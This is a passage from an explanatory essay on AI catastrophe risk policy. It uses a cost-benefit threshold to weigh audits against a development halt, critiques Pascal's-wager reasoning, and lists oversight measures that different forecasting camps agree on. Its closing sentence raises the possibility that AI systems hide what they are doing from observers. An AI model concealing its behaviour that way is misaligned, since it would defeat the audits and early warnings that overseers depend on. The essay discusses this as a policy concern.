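A government can sometimes act sensibly without settling on a probability. Suppose that a measure costs *C* and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction *r*, and that the disaster would cost *L*. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster *p* satisfies:

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The decision then depends only on whether *p* is above or below this threshold. Take a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. If a programme of audits cost $500 million and cut the chance of disaster by a tenth, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000, which is below Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate. Anyone who accepts his range could support the audits without choosing a number within it. If a halt to development cost $5 trillion and cut the chance in half, the threshold would be 1 in 10. That is within his range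 but far above the median estimates of both groups in the tournament, so people who disagree about *p* will disagree about the halt. They may also disagree about *r*, which is a prediction about AI too.

This calculation breaks down if *L* has no limit. Some people count extinction as the loss of every life that might ever follow, which makes *L* so large that the threshold is practically zero. Almost any chance of success then seems to justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Preparing for the worst case, whatever its probability, has the same fault, since someone can always describe a worse case.

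Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their essay wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. Asterisk's joint essay lists several measures that both camps support despite their different expectations. Both camps want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, governments to hire people who understand the technology, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also think no present AI system should have autonomous control over anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

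All of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly harmless, because they would also expose ordinary faults and frauds. If the risk is high, they may be far too little. The AI Futures Project objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them low priority, and a government that adopted only measures useful in a harmless world would be doing roughly that. Transparency and audits could at least give earlier warning that more is needed. Whether the warning would come early enough depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how well they hide what they are doing, and forecasters have to project both from the systems they can observe now.
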